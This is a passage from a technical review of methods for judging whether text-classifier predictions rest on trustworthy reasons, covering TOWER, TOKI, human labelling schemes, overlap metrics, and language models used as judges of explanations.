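The percentages also do not show how common untrustworthy predictions are. Cho and colleagues expected most predictions to be trustworthy, so they selected 501 that TOWER had classified in roughly equal numbers as trustworthy, untrustworthy and undefined. The labellers knew how TOWER worked but had instructions to ignore this. With only 21 untrustworthy cases, each one that an oracle catches or misses changes its detection rate by almost five percentage points.

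Tung and colleagues used much the same procedure for part of TOKI's benchmark, with three trained annotators and a majority-style vote. They sampled 1,000 predictions from six classifiers and kept 245, 226 trustworthy and 19 untrustworthy. Classifier mistakes cannot explain most of the 755 they dropped, since even the weakest classifier was right 75% of the time. Presumably most of the others were dropped because annotators guessed wrong. Annotators also often rejected a prediction when unrelated words had much higher scores than the rest, so they were responding to the sizes of the scores as well as to the words.

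### Guessing the model's output

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, used people's guesses to check the explanation, rather than the labeller as in the procedure above. Crowdworkers saw a whole film review or newsgroup post with the explainer's top 10 or 20 words highlighted. They guessed what the classifier had answered, even if they thought that answer was wrong, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Five workers judged each explanation, at three US cents per judgement, and one task in five was a test question to catch inattentive workers. The experiment produced 15,300 judgements.

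Nguyen wanted to compare explainers and did not label any prediction trustworthy. Tung and colleagues derived labels from the answers afterwards. They kept only the cases in which the classifier was right and converted each worker's answer as follows:

| Worker's guess | Confidence 1–2 | Confidence 3 | Confidence 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the classifier's output | Untrustworthy | No stated verdict | Trustworthy |
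| Differs from it | No stated verdict | No stated verdict | Untrustworthy |

The workers' most common verdict on each prediction became its label, which gave 311 trustworthy and 47 untrustworthy predictions. The empty column matters more than it may seem, because Nguyen reports that most workers chose a confidence of three or four.

A bigger problem is that the workers could read the text. When the classifier is right, a worker can guess its output by classifying the review and ignoring the highlights. Nguyen points out that the classifier's wrong predictions reveal the most about an explanation, since the worker's own reading then leads to the wrong guess. Tung and colleagues left those cases out.

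For correct predictions of one of the two newsgroup classes, workers in Nguyen's study guessed the output 66% of the time when ten random words were highlighted as a baseline. They did no better (65%) when the highlighted words came from word omission, an explainer that deletes each word in turn and measures how much the predicted probability changes. For correctly classified positive film reviews, they guessed correctly 65% of the time with random words and 93% with word omission, so the highlights clearly influenced those guesses. The labels from film reviews are therefore better evidence about the explanations than the labels from newsgroup posts.

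One e-mail from the atheism newsgroup shows how a label could go wrong. The classifier confidently chose Christianity, and the highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "discussions", "seminary" and "question", all of which are more common in the Christianity newsgroup. Workers read the e-mail, saw that it was about atheism, and guessed that the classifier had chosen atheism. If the same words had been highlighted in an e-mail that really was from the Christianity newsgroup, workers would have guessed "Christianity", many of them confidently, and the prediction would have counted as trustworthy even though it rested on "thank" and "mail".

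Hiding the text prevents this. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024), crowdworkers see only the top words and choose a class from them. An explanation succeeds if the right class gets more votes than any other. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) describes a similar task with short fragments of text, but workers must guess the classifier's output, even when it is wrong. Few people could guess atheism from "Posting", "Host" and "Re", so the newsgroup shortcut should fail both tests. But people who see only isolated words can't tell whether "good" came from "not good", and someone who does hundreds of these tasks may start to learn the shortcuts.

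### Scoring several criteria

A single verdict also hides why a judge objects to an explanation. Ledel and Herbold (2022), in *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, planned a study that would score each explanation on four criteria. The classifier under study reads the reports that people file about a software project and decides whether each describes a bug. Two explainers account for its decisions. One is LIME, and the other is SHAP, which scores a word by how much the output changes on average when the word joins various combinations of the others. Raters give +1 if a criterion applies, 0 if they are neutral and -1 if it does not apply. The criteria are:

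- **related**: the important words have a clear relationship to the prediction
- **unambiguous**: the words do not have mixed meanings, or the explanation uses them in the right sense
- **contextual**: the important words have something to do with each other
- **insightful**: the explanation shows something about how the classifier works

Three raters see both explanations side by side, in random order and without the true label. Ledel and Herbold expected each report to take five to ten minutes, or 258 to 515 hours per rater for about 3,100 reports.

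For TOKI's benchmark, Tung and colleagues used the completed study's ratings on only the first two criteria. A rater's verdict is "trustworthy" if the two scores average above 0 and "untrustworthy" if they average below 0, and the most common verdict among the raters becomes the label. Each score has three possible values, so three of the nine possible combinations average exactly 0, and these have no stated verdict.

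One of those three is -1 for related and +1 for unambiguous. A word like "Posting" could get these scores, since its meaning is clear and it has nothing to do with atheism. A typical shortcut might therefore drop out of the benchmark without being labelled untrustworthy. An explanation that is only neutral on relatedness also passes if its words are clear. The benchmark contains 2,187 trustworthy predictions and 45 untrustworthy ones. The classifier was right on about 2,900 of the 3,090 reports, so nearly 700 correct predictions are missing. I would not assume that they were as trustworthy as the rest.

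Judgements like these also depend on the explainer. Ledel and Herbold expected raters to prefer SHAP, but Heo and Lee, in *Explainable AI for Issue Classification*, found the words LIME highlighted easier to interpret. They sorted 300 reports into bugs, enhancements and questions, and collected the words that each explainer highlighted most. For bugs, LIME's list included "bug", "reproduce", "steps", "expected" and "behavior", while SHAP's included "Describe the", "Steps to" and "images".

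SHAP's list may be more informative, though. "Describe the" and "Steps to" look like headings from a bug-report form, and a classifier that relies on them is using much the same shortcut as one that relies on newsgroup headers. LIME's "steps", "reproduce" and "expected" could come from the same headings, but a rater would probably pass them because, as single words, they look like sensible reasons for calling something a bug.

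### Comparing with marked reasons

Annotators can also highlight the words in a text that justify its label before anyone trains a classifier on it. A program later compares these words with the classifier's explanation. The highlights stay usable when the classifier changes, so this takes much less work than asking people about every new explanation.

Tung and colleagues did this with two datasets. HateXplain contains posts labelled for hate speech, with a 0 or 1 for each word. CAMS contains social-media posts about mental health, in which annotators highlighted phrases. If $E$ is the set of words in the explanation and $G$ the set of marked words, then

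$$\text{explanation precision} = \frac{|E \cap G|}{|E|}$$

and the prediction is trustworthy if this is at least 0.5. The explanations have ten words, so five of them must be marked.

Suppose a post belongs to the class "jobs and careers", and the annotator marked the phrase "since I lost my job in March I can't sleep or pay the rent", which contains 13 different words. The explanation consists of "I", "my", "in", "or" and "the", plus five words from elsewhere in the post. Its precision is 5/10, so the prediction passes. Yet the explanation omits eight of the 13 marked words, including "lost", "job", "pay" and "rent", and none of the five matching words relates to work.

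Suppose the annotator marked only "lost my job", and the explanation includes those three words and seven others. Its precision is 3/10, so the prediction fails. With ten-word explanations, any post with fewer than five marked words fails, whatever the classifier relied on.

Other measures of overlap give different results for these examples. *HateXplain* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, uses intersection over union, which divides the number of shared words by the number of words that appear in either set, and counts a score above 0.5 as a match. The two examples score 0.28 and 0.30, so neither is a match. The paper also reports recall, the share of marked words that the explanation contains, which is 0.38 for the first example and 1 for the second. The low recall in the first example shows that the explanation missed marked words, but an explanation can get perfect recall by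 listing the whole post.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) objects that overlap measures of this kind depend on a fixed threshold, ignore how important each word is, and miss synonyms. If the annotator marked "fired" and the classifier relied on "sacked" in the next sentence, the overlap is zero. Overlap also depends on the explainer. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) compares four explainers on HateXplain and a second dataset. Attention, which uses the weights the network gives to different words, overlapped most with the marked reasons on both datasets, and LIME overlapped least. The same prediction from the same classifier could therefore pass with one explainer and fail with another.

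For images, the equivalent of marked words is an outline or box around the object. The pointing game takes the highest-scoring pixel in the heatmap and counts a hit if it falls inside the marked region and a miss otherwise. Researchers normally report the share of hits to compare explainers, but a tester could treat each hit as a pass and each miss as a fail.

The pointing game needs no precision threshold, but it ignores every pixel except the brightest. A classifier that recognises boats mainly by the water around them still passes if the brightest pixel is on the hull. Large objects also make it easier to pass by chance, since a randomly chosen pixel passes 80% of the time when a boat fills 80% of the picture.

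### What is in the TOKI benchmark

Together, these rules produced the roughly 8,000 labels in the benchmark that Tung and colleagues use to evaluate TOKI:

| Source of the predictions | How the label came about | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroups | Guess of the output, with confidence | 311 | 47 | 13% |
| CAMS | Precision against marked phrases | 1,206 | 739 | 38% |
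| HateXplain | Precision against marked words | 3,002 | 304 | 9% |
| Software issues | Scores on two criteria | 2,187 | 45 | 2% |
| Six further datasets | Direct verdict after a guess | 226 | 19 | 8% |

About 65% of the labels come from CAMS and HateXplain, where people marked the texts but did not judge the explanations. CAMS alone accounts for 64% of the untrustworthy predictions. Its classifier is right only 40% of the time, so its predictions may well be based on worse reasons than the others, but the precision rule could also explain some of the difference. Tung and colleagues acknowledge that the existing studies did not label trustworthiness directly, so they added their own dataset, which makes up 3% of the benchmark.

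### Whether plausibility is the right standard

All of these methods measure whether an explanation agrees with people. Some researchers think this is the wrong thing to measure, partly because it rewards whatever convinces people. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier study in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a machine's predictions even when the words were random. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked language models to explain their own answers and found that the explanations largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully follow the models' decision process. They note that Agarwal and colleagues reported a similar gap in 2024. The concern is that people will act like Jacovi and Goldberg's judge, who mistakes a convincing text for the model's actual reasoning.

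People judging plausibility may also fail a model for using a valid reason they don't know. A classifier for medical images might pick up a real sign of disease that no doctor has described, and every doctor judging its explanations would fail it. Familiar reasons can also be hard to judge. Nguyen found that a film-review classifier associated "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews because of the films in its training data. Most people would call that a shortcut, but someone could argue that a famous director's name does provide weak evidence of a good review.

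The usual reply is that an oracle grades the classifier, not the explainer, so absurd reasons count against the classifier if the explanation is faithful. This seems right, but the argument depends entirely on the explanation being faithful.

| | Plausible, so the verdict is pass | Implausible, so the verdict is fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explanation** | Right, unless the reason only looks good | Right, unless the reason is valid but unfamiliar |
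| **Unfaithful explanation** | A miss if the classifier's actual reasons are bad | A false alarm if its actual reasons are good |

In the bottom row, a verdict can be right only by luck, because the judge sees reasons that the classifier did not use. The objection about convincing explanations belongs in the bottom left cell, and the unknown sign of disease in the top right. The headings of the bug-report form belong in the top left. Even a perfectly faithful explainer would not help there, because "reproduce" is a plausible reason for calling a report a bug.

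After a fail, the tester knows which words are suspicious and can delete them or add them to other texts to see whether the prediction changes, as Tung and colleagues did with the Amazon review. If nothing changes, the explainer is probably at fault. After a pass, the tester has no suspicious words to check, so a classifier with a convincing but unfaithful explanation will usually go unexamined.

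## Plausibility computed automatically

TOWER and TOKI try to reproduce people's judgments of plausibility with word embeddings. An embedding model turns each word into a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, which it learns from large amounts of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

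which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. In a popular embedding model trained on news, "Post" has a similarity of only 0.054 to "Christianity" and 0.065 to "Atheism", Cho and colleagues report. They propose that low similarity between the explanation's words and the class name is a sign of a bad reason. If that works, a tester can check thousands of explanations without paying anyone to read them.

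### How TOWER reaches a verdict

TOWER starts with LIME's explanation of a correct prediction. It discards words that count against the predicted class and keeps the five or ten highest-scoring of the rest. Five embedding models (FastText, GloVe, NNLM, Swivel and the Universal Sentence Encoder) then compare each word with the class name, which must be a single word. Cho and colleagues use five models so that the quirks of any one matter less.

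A similarity of 0.3 may be high for one embedding model and ordinary for another, so each model needs its own threshold for calling two words related. To find it, Cho and colleagues looked up synonyms for 1,000 common English words in a dictionary, which gave them about 32,000 related pairs. They paired the same words at random to get an equal number of unrelated pairs. They then used binary search to find the threshold that balances precision and recall when separating the two sets.

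Synonyms are a narrow kind of related words. "Penguin" and "Antarctica" are related, but no dictionary lists them as synonyms. Tung and colleagues themselves point out that "desk" and "chair" are related but not similar, yet TOKI sets its threshold with the same synonym pairs. A threshold learned from synonyms is probably too strict for good reasons that merely belong to the same topic.

Scores close to the threshold are not precise enough to trust, so TOWER can treat a band around it as undecided. If the threshold is 0.30, a word scoring 0.31 then counts as neither related nor unrelated. TOWER combines the five models' answers for each word by a vote or by taking the share of models that gave each answer. Suppose it uses shares, and four models answer "unrelated" and one "undecided" for one word, while all five answer "related" for a second word. Averaging the shares for the two words gives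 0.5 for trustworthy, 0.4 for untrustworthy and 0.1 for undecided. TOWER can also take the largest of the three as its verdict (plurality), or apply the one-word rule, which passes a prediction if at least one word is related to the class.

### Tuning TOWER on damaged classifiers

These options, together with a few others, give 96 possible configurations. Choosing among them requires examples of bad reasons, and Cho and colleagues had no labelled examples to begin with. They therefore trained classifiers on deliberately damaged data, on the assumption that more damage leads to worse reasons. They used four kinds of damage:

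- **planted bias:** a random Wikipedia sentence added to every damaged text, with a different sentence for each class
- **wrong labels:** a randomly chosen wrong class in place of the right one
- **removed words:** 30–70% of the words deleted from a text
- **restored headers:** the headers and footers put back into newsgroup posts

They damaged 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training texts. They repeated this for four kinds of classifier and five datasets, except for the headers, which only the newsgroup data has. Five training runs at each level produced about 1,600 classifiers in total. The best configuration was the one whose trustworthiness scores fell most steeply as the damage increased.

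The following table shows averages of the slopes that Cho and colleagues report for that configuration. A change of -0.31 means that the trustworthy share of TOWER's decided score fell by 0.31 between no damage and full damage.

| Damage to the training data | Average change | Range across classifiers and datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bias | -0.31 | -0.57 to -0.07 |
| Wrong labels | -0.20 | -0.43 to -0.03 |
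| Restored newsgroup headers | -0.07 | -0.13 to +0.01 |
| Removed words | +0.02 | -0.04 to +0.22 |

Word removal hardly affects the scores. Cho and colleagues reasonably suggest that a classifier trained on texts with missing words will make more mistakes, but that when it is right, its reasons may be as good as before.

The result for planted bias is less impressive than it looks. Cho and colleagues ended up choosing the configuration by its response to planted bias alone, so a steep fall there is partly a product of the selection. Planted bias is also about the easiest case for TOWER, because words from a random Wikipedia sentence will rarely relate to the class name and every damaged text in a class contains the same ones. The newsgroup headers are much closer to a shortcut that a tester might meet in practice, since "Posting" came from them. For the headers, TOWER's scores fell by at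 most 0.13, and they rose slightly for one of the four classifiers.

Cho and colleagues conclude that planted bias represents untrustworthiness best, but add that this assumes TOWER's verdicts are accurate. The argument is therefore circular, because the damaged classifiers were supposed to show whether the verdicts are accurate.

### TOWER against human labels

TOWER did much worse when compared with the 328 human labels. It caught 10 of the 21 predictions that people had labeled untrustworthy (recall 0.48), and only about one in seven of its fail verdicts was right (precision 0.14).

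The rest of the outcome follows from the scores and totals that Cho and colleagues give:

| Human label | TOWER passes | TOWER fails | TOWER undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 117 | 60 | 116 | 293 |
| Untrustworthy | 3 | 10 | 8 | 21 |
| Undefined | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |

Cho and colleagues describe the 60 errors as "falsely labelled trustworthy", which cannot be right. Only 21 predictions were untrustworthy, and TOWER caught 10 of them, so it could have wrongly passed 11 at most. The 60 must be false alarms, meaning trustworthy predictions that TOWER labelled untrustworthy. This also fits their remark that TOWER is biased against calling predictions trustworthy.

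TOWER's verdicts do carry some information. Of the predictions TOWER failed, people had judged 14% untrustworthy, compared with 2% of those it passed. But the difference is based on 13 predictions, and TOWER gave no verdict on 127 of the 328. Cho and colleagues accept that the configuration performed poorly and suggest that artificial noise may be a bad substitute for the faults in real classifiers.

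### TOKI's keywords

Tung and colleagues presented TOKI in 2025 at FSE, a software-engineering conference. The team included three of TOWER's four authors, Cho among them. Like TOWER, TOKI uses semantic relatedness, but it doesn't compare each word only with the class name, because a word can be related to a class through another word. "Extension" is not obviously related to "computer", but it is close to "file", and "file" is close to "computer". TOKI looks for groups of words like these and uses them as keywords for the class.

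It finds the keywords for a class $c$ in four steps. First, it explains the predictions for that class that the classifier $f$ gets right on its own training data $X$:

$$E_c = \{e(f,x) \mid x \in X,\ f(x) = c\}$$

where $c$ is the true class of $x$ and $e(f,x)$ is a list of words with their importance scores. Second, it collects all the words from these explanations into a pool $W_c$ and records each word's average score. (The averages have no effect on the verdict.) Third, it sorts the pool into clusters of words with similar embeddings. The procedure merges nearby words step by step into larger groups and stops at a set distance, $\theta_{dist}$. Fourth, it averages the vectors in each cluster $C_i$ and keeps the cluster if the average is close enough to the class name:

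$$K_c = \bigcup \{C_i \mid \text{sim}(\overline{C_i}, c) \ge \theta_{relate}\}, \qquad F_c = W_c \setminus K_c$$

$K_c$ contains the keywords and $F_c$ contains all the other words in the pool. If "file", "folder" and "extension" form a cluster whose average is close to "computer", all three become keywords, even though "extension" would not have qualified on its own.

To judge a new prediction, TOKI takes each word $w$ in its explanation and finds the most similar word in the pool. If that word is a keyword, $w$ counts as related to the class:

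$$r(w,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_{k \in K_c} \text{sim}(k,w) \ge \max_{u \in F_c} \text{sim}(u,w) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Finally, it adds up the importance scores $s_i$ of the related and the unrelated words and passes the prediction if the related words weigh at least as much:

$$IS_{rel} = \sum_i s_i\, r(w_i,c), \qquad IS_{unr} = \sum_i s_i\,(1 - r(w_i,c)), \qquad \text{pass} \iff IS_{rel} \ge IS_{unr}$$

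TOKI uses six embedding models, TOWER's five plus BERT. The models vote on which words are keywords, then vote again on which words in an explanation are related. TOKI has no undecided verdict.

Take an invented explanation for the class "negative", modelled on the Amazon review whose top words had little to do with sentiment. The words and scores are "back" 0.20, "the" 0.15, "anything" 0.12, "slow" 0.10 and "through" 0.08. Say that the word most similar to "slow" in the pool is the keyword "sluggish", while the other four words are themselves in the pool as non-keywords. Only "slow" is then related, so

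$$IS_{rel} = 0.10, \qquad IS_{unr} = 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.55$$

and the prediction fails. If "slow" had a score of 0.60 instead, the prediction would pass, even though four of its five words would still be unrelated. A rule that merely counts words, like TOWER's plurality option, would fail it in both cases. TOKI's weighting is closer to what the annotators did, since they too took the sizes of the scores into account.

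### How well TOKI agrees with the labels

Tung and colleagues compared TOKI with two simpler oracles on their benchmark of about 8,000 labels. The first ignores the explanation and passes a prediction if the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class, is at least 0.9. The second is TOKI without keywords, which compares each word directly with the class name, much as TOWER does.

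In the table, "passed" is the percentage of trustworthy predictions that the oracle passes, and "caught" is the percentage of untrustworthy predictions that it fails. The G-mean is the square root of the product of these two rates, as fractions, so an oracle that passes everything gets 0. TOKI uses LIME throughout.

| Labels | Oracle | Accuracy (%) | Passed (%) | Caught (%) | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
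| Film reviews and newsgroups | TOKI | 93.0 | 97.4 | 63.8 | 0.79 |
| | Confidence | 77.1 | 83.6 | 34.0 | 0.53 |
| | Without keywords | 30.2 | 20.9 | 91.5 | 0.44 |
| CAMS | TOKI | 87.8 | 94.1 | 77.5 | 0.85 |
| | Confidence | 61.5 | 54.3 | 73.2 | 0.63 |
| | Without keywords | 42.2 | 34.3 | 55.1 | 0.43 |
| HateXplain | TOKI | 93.3 | 96.1 | 66.1 | 0.80 |
| | Confidence | 64.0 | 64.5 | 60.5 | 0.62 |
| | Without keywords | 10.3 | 1.4 | 98.4 | 0.12 |
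| Software issues | TOKI | 95.8 | 96.3 | 68.9 | 0.81 |
| | Confidence | 94.4 | 95.9 | 20.0 | 0.44 |
| | Without keywords | 10.9 | 1.0 | 48.9 | 0.07 |
| Six further datasets | TOKI | 92.2 | 93.8 | 73.7 | 0.83 |
| | Confidence | 86.1 | 92.5 | 10.5 | 0.31 |
| | Without keywords | 40.8 | 40.3 | 47.4 | 0.44 |

The G-means here are recalculated because two of the printed ones are wrong. For software issues, Tung and colleagues report 0.312 for confidence and 0.007 for the version without keywords, but their percentages give 0.438 and 0.070. If the version without keywords passes 1.0% of the trustworthy predictions and catches 48.9% of the untrustworthy ones, its accuracy should be about 2%, not the printed 10.9%. A pass rate of about 10% would fit the printed accuracy and raise the G-mean to roughly 0.22, still the lowest of the three oracles on those labels.

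The abstract also claims that TOKI has "142% higher accuracy" than the confidence baseline, but the results do not support this. The relative gain in accuracy is 46% on HateXplain, 43% on CAMS, 21% on film reviews and newsgroups, 7% on the six further datasets and about 1% on software issues. The 142% may be left over from an earlier version, since the abstract that Tung and colleagues supplied for the conference programme has the same figure but mentions about 6,000 predictions rather than 8,000. Or someone may have misread TOKI's accuracy on CAMS, which is about 143% of the baseline's, as a gain of 142%.

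Even so, TOKI has the highest G-mean on all five sets of labels, mostly because of the keywords. Without them, the oracle gives a fail verdict to almost 99% of the trustworthy predictions on HateXplain. A threshold learned from synonyms would have this effect, because few of the words that make a post hateful are synonyms of the class name.

These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Tung and colleagues chose $\theta_{dist} = 0.3$ and the confidence threshold of 0.9 by trying different values on the same labels they then used for scoring. This matters less for the larger sets, since one setting cannot adapt much to thousands of labels. When $\theta_{dist}$ is above 0.6, the clusters grow so large that TOKI treats every word as a keyword and tends to pass everything. The best value was between 0.2 and 0.4 for every classifier, but a tester with a new classifier and no labels could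 not check whether 0.3 suits it.

The six further datasets matter most here because they are the only ones where people judged the explanations directly. TOKI caught 14 of the 19 untrustworthy predictions and raised 14 false alarms. It gave 226 correct verdicts out of 245, the same number as an oracle that passes every prediction, which is a reason to ignore accuracy and look at the other columns.

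There is also some evidence that the weaknesses TOKI finds are real. An attack built on its word lists flipped 36% of Amazon-review predictions, compared with 19% for A2T, an established attack. The two did about equally well on film reviews and newsgroup posts.

### Confidence as a stand-in

Checking confidence takes much less computation than explaining a prediction, because the classifier already outputs it. Confidence also gives some information about trustworthiness. Depending on the dataset, 76% to 99% of predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were trustworthy, compared with 51% to 92% of those below 0.8.

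But no threshold separates trustworthy from untrustworthy predictions well. Tung and colleagues plotted the results for every threshold and found that confidence did only slightly better than chance on most labels. It did worse than chance on the six further datasets, but these contained only 19 untrustworthy predictions, so that result could be an accident. At the chosen threshold of 0.9, confidence caught 2 of the 19.

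This is to be expected if shortcuts are common in the training data. Almost every post containing "Posting" came from the atheism group, so a classifier that relies on the word is likely to be confident. Its probabilities measure how consistently a pattern occurred with a class during training, and a shortcut can be as consistent as a valid reason.

*UntrustVul* (Nguyen Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025), a successor to TOKI with the same lead author, found much the same in models that look for security holes in code. It measured how much the lines each model relied on overlapped with the vulnerable lines, and compared this with the model's confidence. The rank correlation, which runs from -1 to 1, was 0.11 for one model and between -0.19 and -0.14 for the other three, so for those three the overlap tended to be slightly lower when confidence was higher.

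### How much depends on the explainer

TOKI can use any explainer that scores words. Tung and colleagues also tried word omission and the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in a word's vector. LIME gave the highest G-mean wherever they compared all three:

| Labels | LIME | Word omission | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroups | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
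| CAMS | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| HateXplain | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The comparison between explainers does not establish that LIME is the best one for the job. On CAMS and HateXplain, a prediction's label depends on how many of the explanation's words the annotators had marked. A different explainer picks different words, so the labels change along with TOKI's verdicts.

Based on the published scores, about 91% of the predictions on HateXplain are trustworthy if LIME explains them, but only about 25% are if the gradient does, even though the classifier, the 3,306 predictions and the human highlights are the same. On CAMS, the share is higher with the gradient (about 82%) than with LIME (about 62%). Most of the benchmark's labels therefore depend on the explainer as well as the prediction, so a tester who reports that 91% of a classifier's predictions are trustworthy has to say which explainer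 was used.

TOKI is efficient and lightweight, as Tung and colleagues describe it, only with some explainers. On HateXplain with LIME, finding the keywords took about four days on a laptop, and each verdict took more than two minutes. Nearly all of this time goes into running a large classifier on the 5,000 altered copies that LIME makes of each text. With word omission, finding the keywords took 77 minutes and each verdict took about a second and a half. A person might well judge a word list faster than LIME can produce it on that laptop, but the laptop costs less per hour and can run overnight.

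### What relatedness misses

Cho and colleagues suspect that TOWER has trouble with broad class names such as "positive", since almost any adjective could be a reason for that class, whereas "hockey" has an obvious vocabulary. They point out that 32 of the 63 predictions where TOWER and the labellers gave opposite verdicts (51%) come from the three review datasets, whose classes are "positive" and "negative". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those datasets also account for 151 of all 328 predictions (46%). The idea may still be right. The remedy they suggest, replacing the class name with a longer description of the class, resembles what TOKI does with keywords.

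Both tools also process words one at a time. In "not good", the "not" has no effect on whether "good" counts as related to "negative". TOKI's word pool has one entry per word, regardless of the sentence it came from, although Tung and colleagues mention that "bank" is related to economics in a sentence about small firms but not in one about a river.

Opposites are also a problem, because embeddings often place words that people use in the same contexts close together. Tung and colleagues note that GloVe places "expensive" close to "cheaper", and their definition of relatedness even includes opposites such as "hot" and "cold". This does little harm when the classes are topics, but when they are sentiments, "terrible" could count as a good reason for calling a review positive. Neither tool checks whether a word fits another class better, though Cho and colleagues list this as a possible improvement.

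A shortcut related to the class, such as the heading "Steps to reproduce" on a bug-report form, will probably also pass.

Because the class name "vulnerable" doesn't help in judging a line of code, UntrustVul instead compares the lines that a model relied on with lines from known vulnerabilities. A line counts as irrelevant if it resembles none of them and does not influence another line that does. In one example, a function opens a file without checking whether someone has redirected it. The model correctly calls the function vulnerable, but the faulty line accounts for only 8% of the importance, while three irrelevant lines account for 27%, 19% and 18%.

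Nguyen Tung and colleagues tested UntrustVul on four models and four datasets and report AUCs of 0.72 to 0.88. The AUC is the chance that the oracle ranks a random trustworthy prediction above a random untrustworthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. Past cases seem to be a workable standard in fields that have recorded them, such as computer security. The main weakness the researchers describe is that a prediction passes if it relies on a harmless line that looks like a vulnerable one.

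### Language models as judges

A language model can read a whole text, so it could recognise "not good", tell a river bank from a savings bank, and perhaps notice that "Steps to reproduce" is a heading on a form. An obvious design would show it the text, the predicted class and LIME's top words, and ask whether those words are good reasons for the prediction. Neither Tung and colleagues nor Nguyen Tung and colleagues include such a judge in their comparisons. A literature search found no study that tests language models on exactly this task against human trustworthiness labels, although one may exist.

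The closest match is probably *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used LIME explanations but no text. Its classifier distinguished two species of iris by four measurements of the flower. Thirty-eight people saw six flowers with a LIME explanation, an explanation that showed similar flowers, or no explanation. They guessed the species and rated from 1 to 5 how understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and trustworthy they found the explanation. GPT-4o and a small Mistral model each did the same tasks 38 times.

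For the LIME explanations, GPT-4o's ratings did not differ significantly from people's on any of the five questions, while Mistral's differed on four. But for the explanations with similar flowers, GPT-4o's ratings also differed from people's on four. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can rate explanations in this way but are not ready to replace human judges.

Their experiment provides little evidence about oracles, though. The classifier was right about all six flowers and the explanations agreed with it, so the judges had no bad reasons to catch. GPT-4o's ratings also barely varied across its 38 runs, so the runs amount to roughly one judge's opinion rather than 38 people's.

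Court cases bring the comparison closer to text classifiers. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) covers classifiers that predict the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Language models and a legal expert judged whether the passages extracted as reasons were sufficient and supported the outcome. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

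$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is useful here because most predictions are trustworthy. Leaving out the undefined cases, a judge that passed everything in Cho and colleagues' data would agree with people 93% of the time and still have a kappa of 0.

Most of the models reached a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 with the expert on whether the passages were sufficient, after seeing examples of the expert's judgments. That counts as fair agreement, but the estimates are unreliable because they come from only 30 documents. The language models also often disagreed with one another about the same document.

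*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), another study of the same court, had three language models and three people score legal reasoning written by language models. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average human score. The study concludes that the models share a pattern of their own rather than a human standard. That may be true, but the three people barely agreed, so their average is noisy and any judge's scores would correlate weakly with it.

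Adding more embedding models as judges may not help much. Cho and colleagues ask whether TOWER merely moves the need for trust from the classifier to the embedding models, and answer that using several models reduces the effect of any one model's errors. This works only if the models make different errors, and language models trained on similar text may well make the same ones.

Other comparisons are more favourable:

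| Study | What people and models judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Judge's Verdict* (2025) | Whether an answer is accurate | Best models: kappa 0.78–0.82; people among themselves: 0.80 |
| *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) | Explanations of what parts of a neural network do | Kappa 0.75 for the description, 0.86 for the task, 0.48 for plans to validate it |
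| *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) | Explanations of why a program failed | High on causes and fixes, lower on brevity |

The models do best where there is something definite to check, such as the accuracy of an answer or the cause of a crash. It is less clear how well they judge plausibility, where the standard is what people accept. The study of program failures is also small, with 24 explanations and 12 participants.

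How the tester words the question can matter more than which model answers it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) looks at explanations that language models gave for denied requests. Suppose an office rejects an application because a form is missing and the applicant's income is too low. An explanation that mentions only the form is true, but sending in the form will not change the outcome. Three language models each rated 2,800 such explanations, and an exact check established whether changing the facts each explanation named would have got the request approved.

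When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings hardly separated the explanations that would have worked from the rest, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62. They also had almost no relation to whether the explanations were faithful (0.54 to 0.56), so the weak result isn't just because a true explanation can still be bad advice. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. This suggests that "are these good reasons?" is a poor prompt for an oracle. A more specific question, such as "would these words still point to atheism in a post from another website?", might work better, though nobody seems to have tried it.

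Explanations can also mislead a judge that reads them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the answers to questions about images fixed and changed only the accompanying explanations. Plausible explanations swayed the judges' verdicts, and the size of the effect varied between judges and datasets. An oracle that uses LIME should be less exposed to this problem, because LIME's explanations are lists of words, which are less persuasive than a fluent paragraph.

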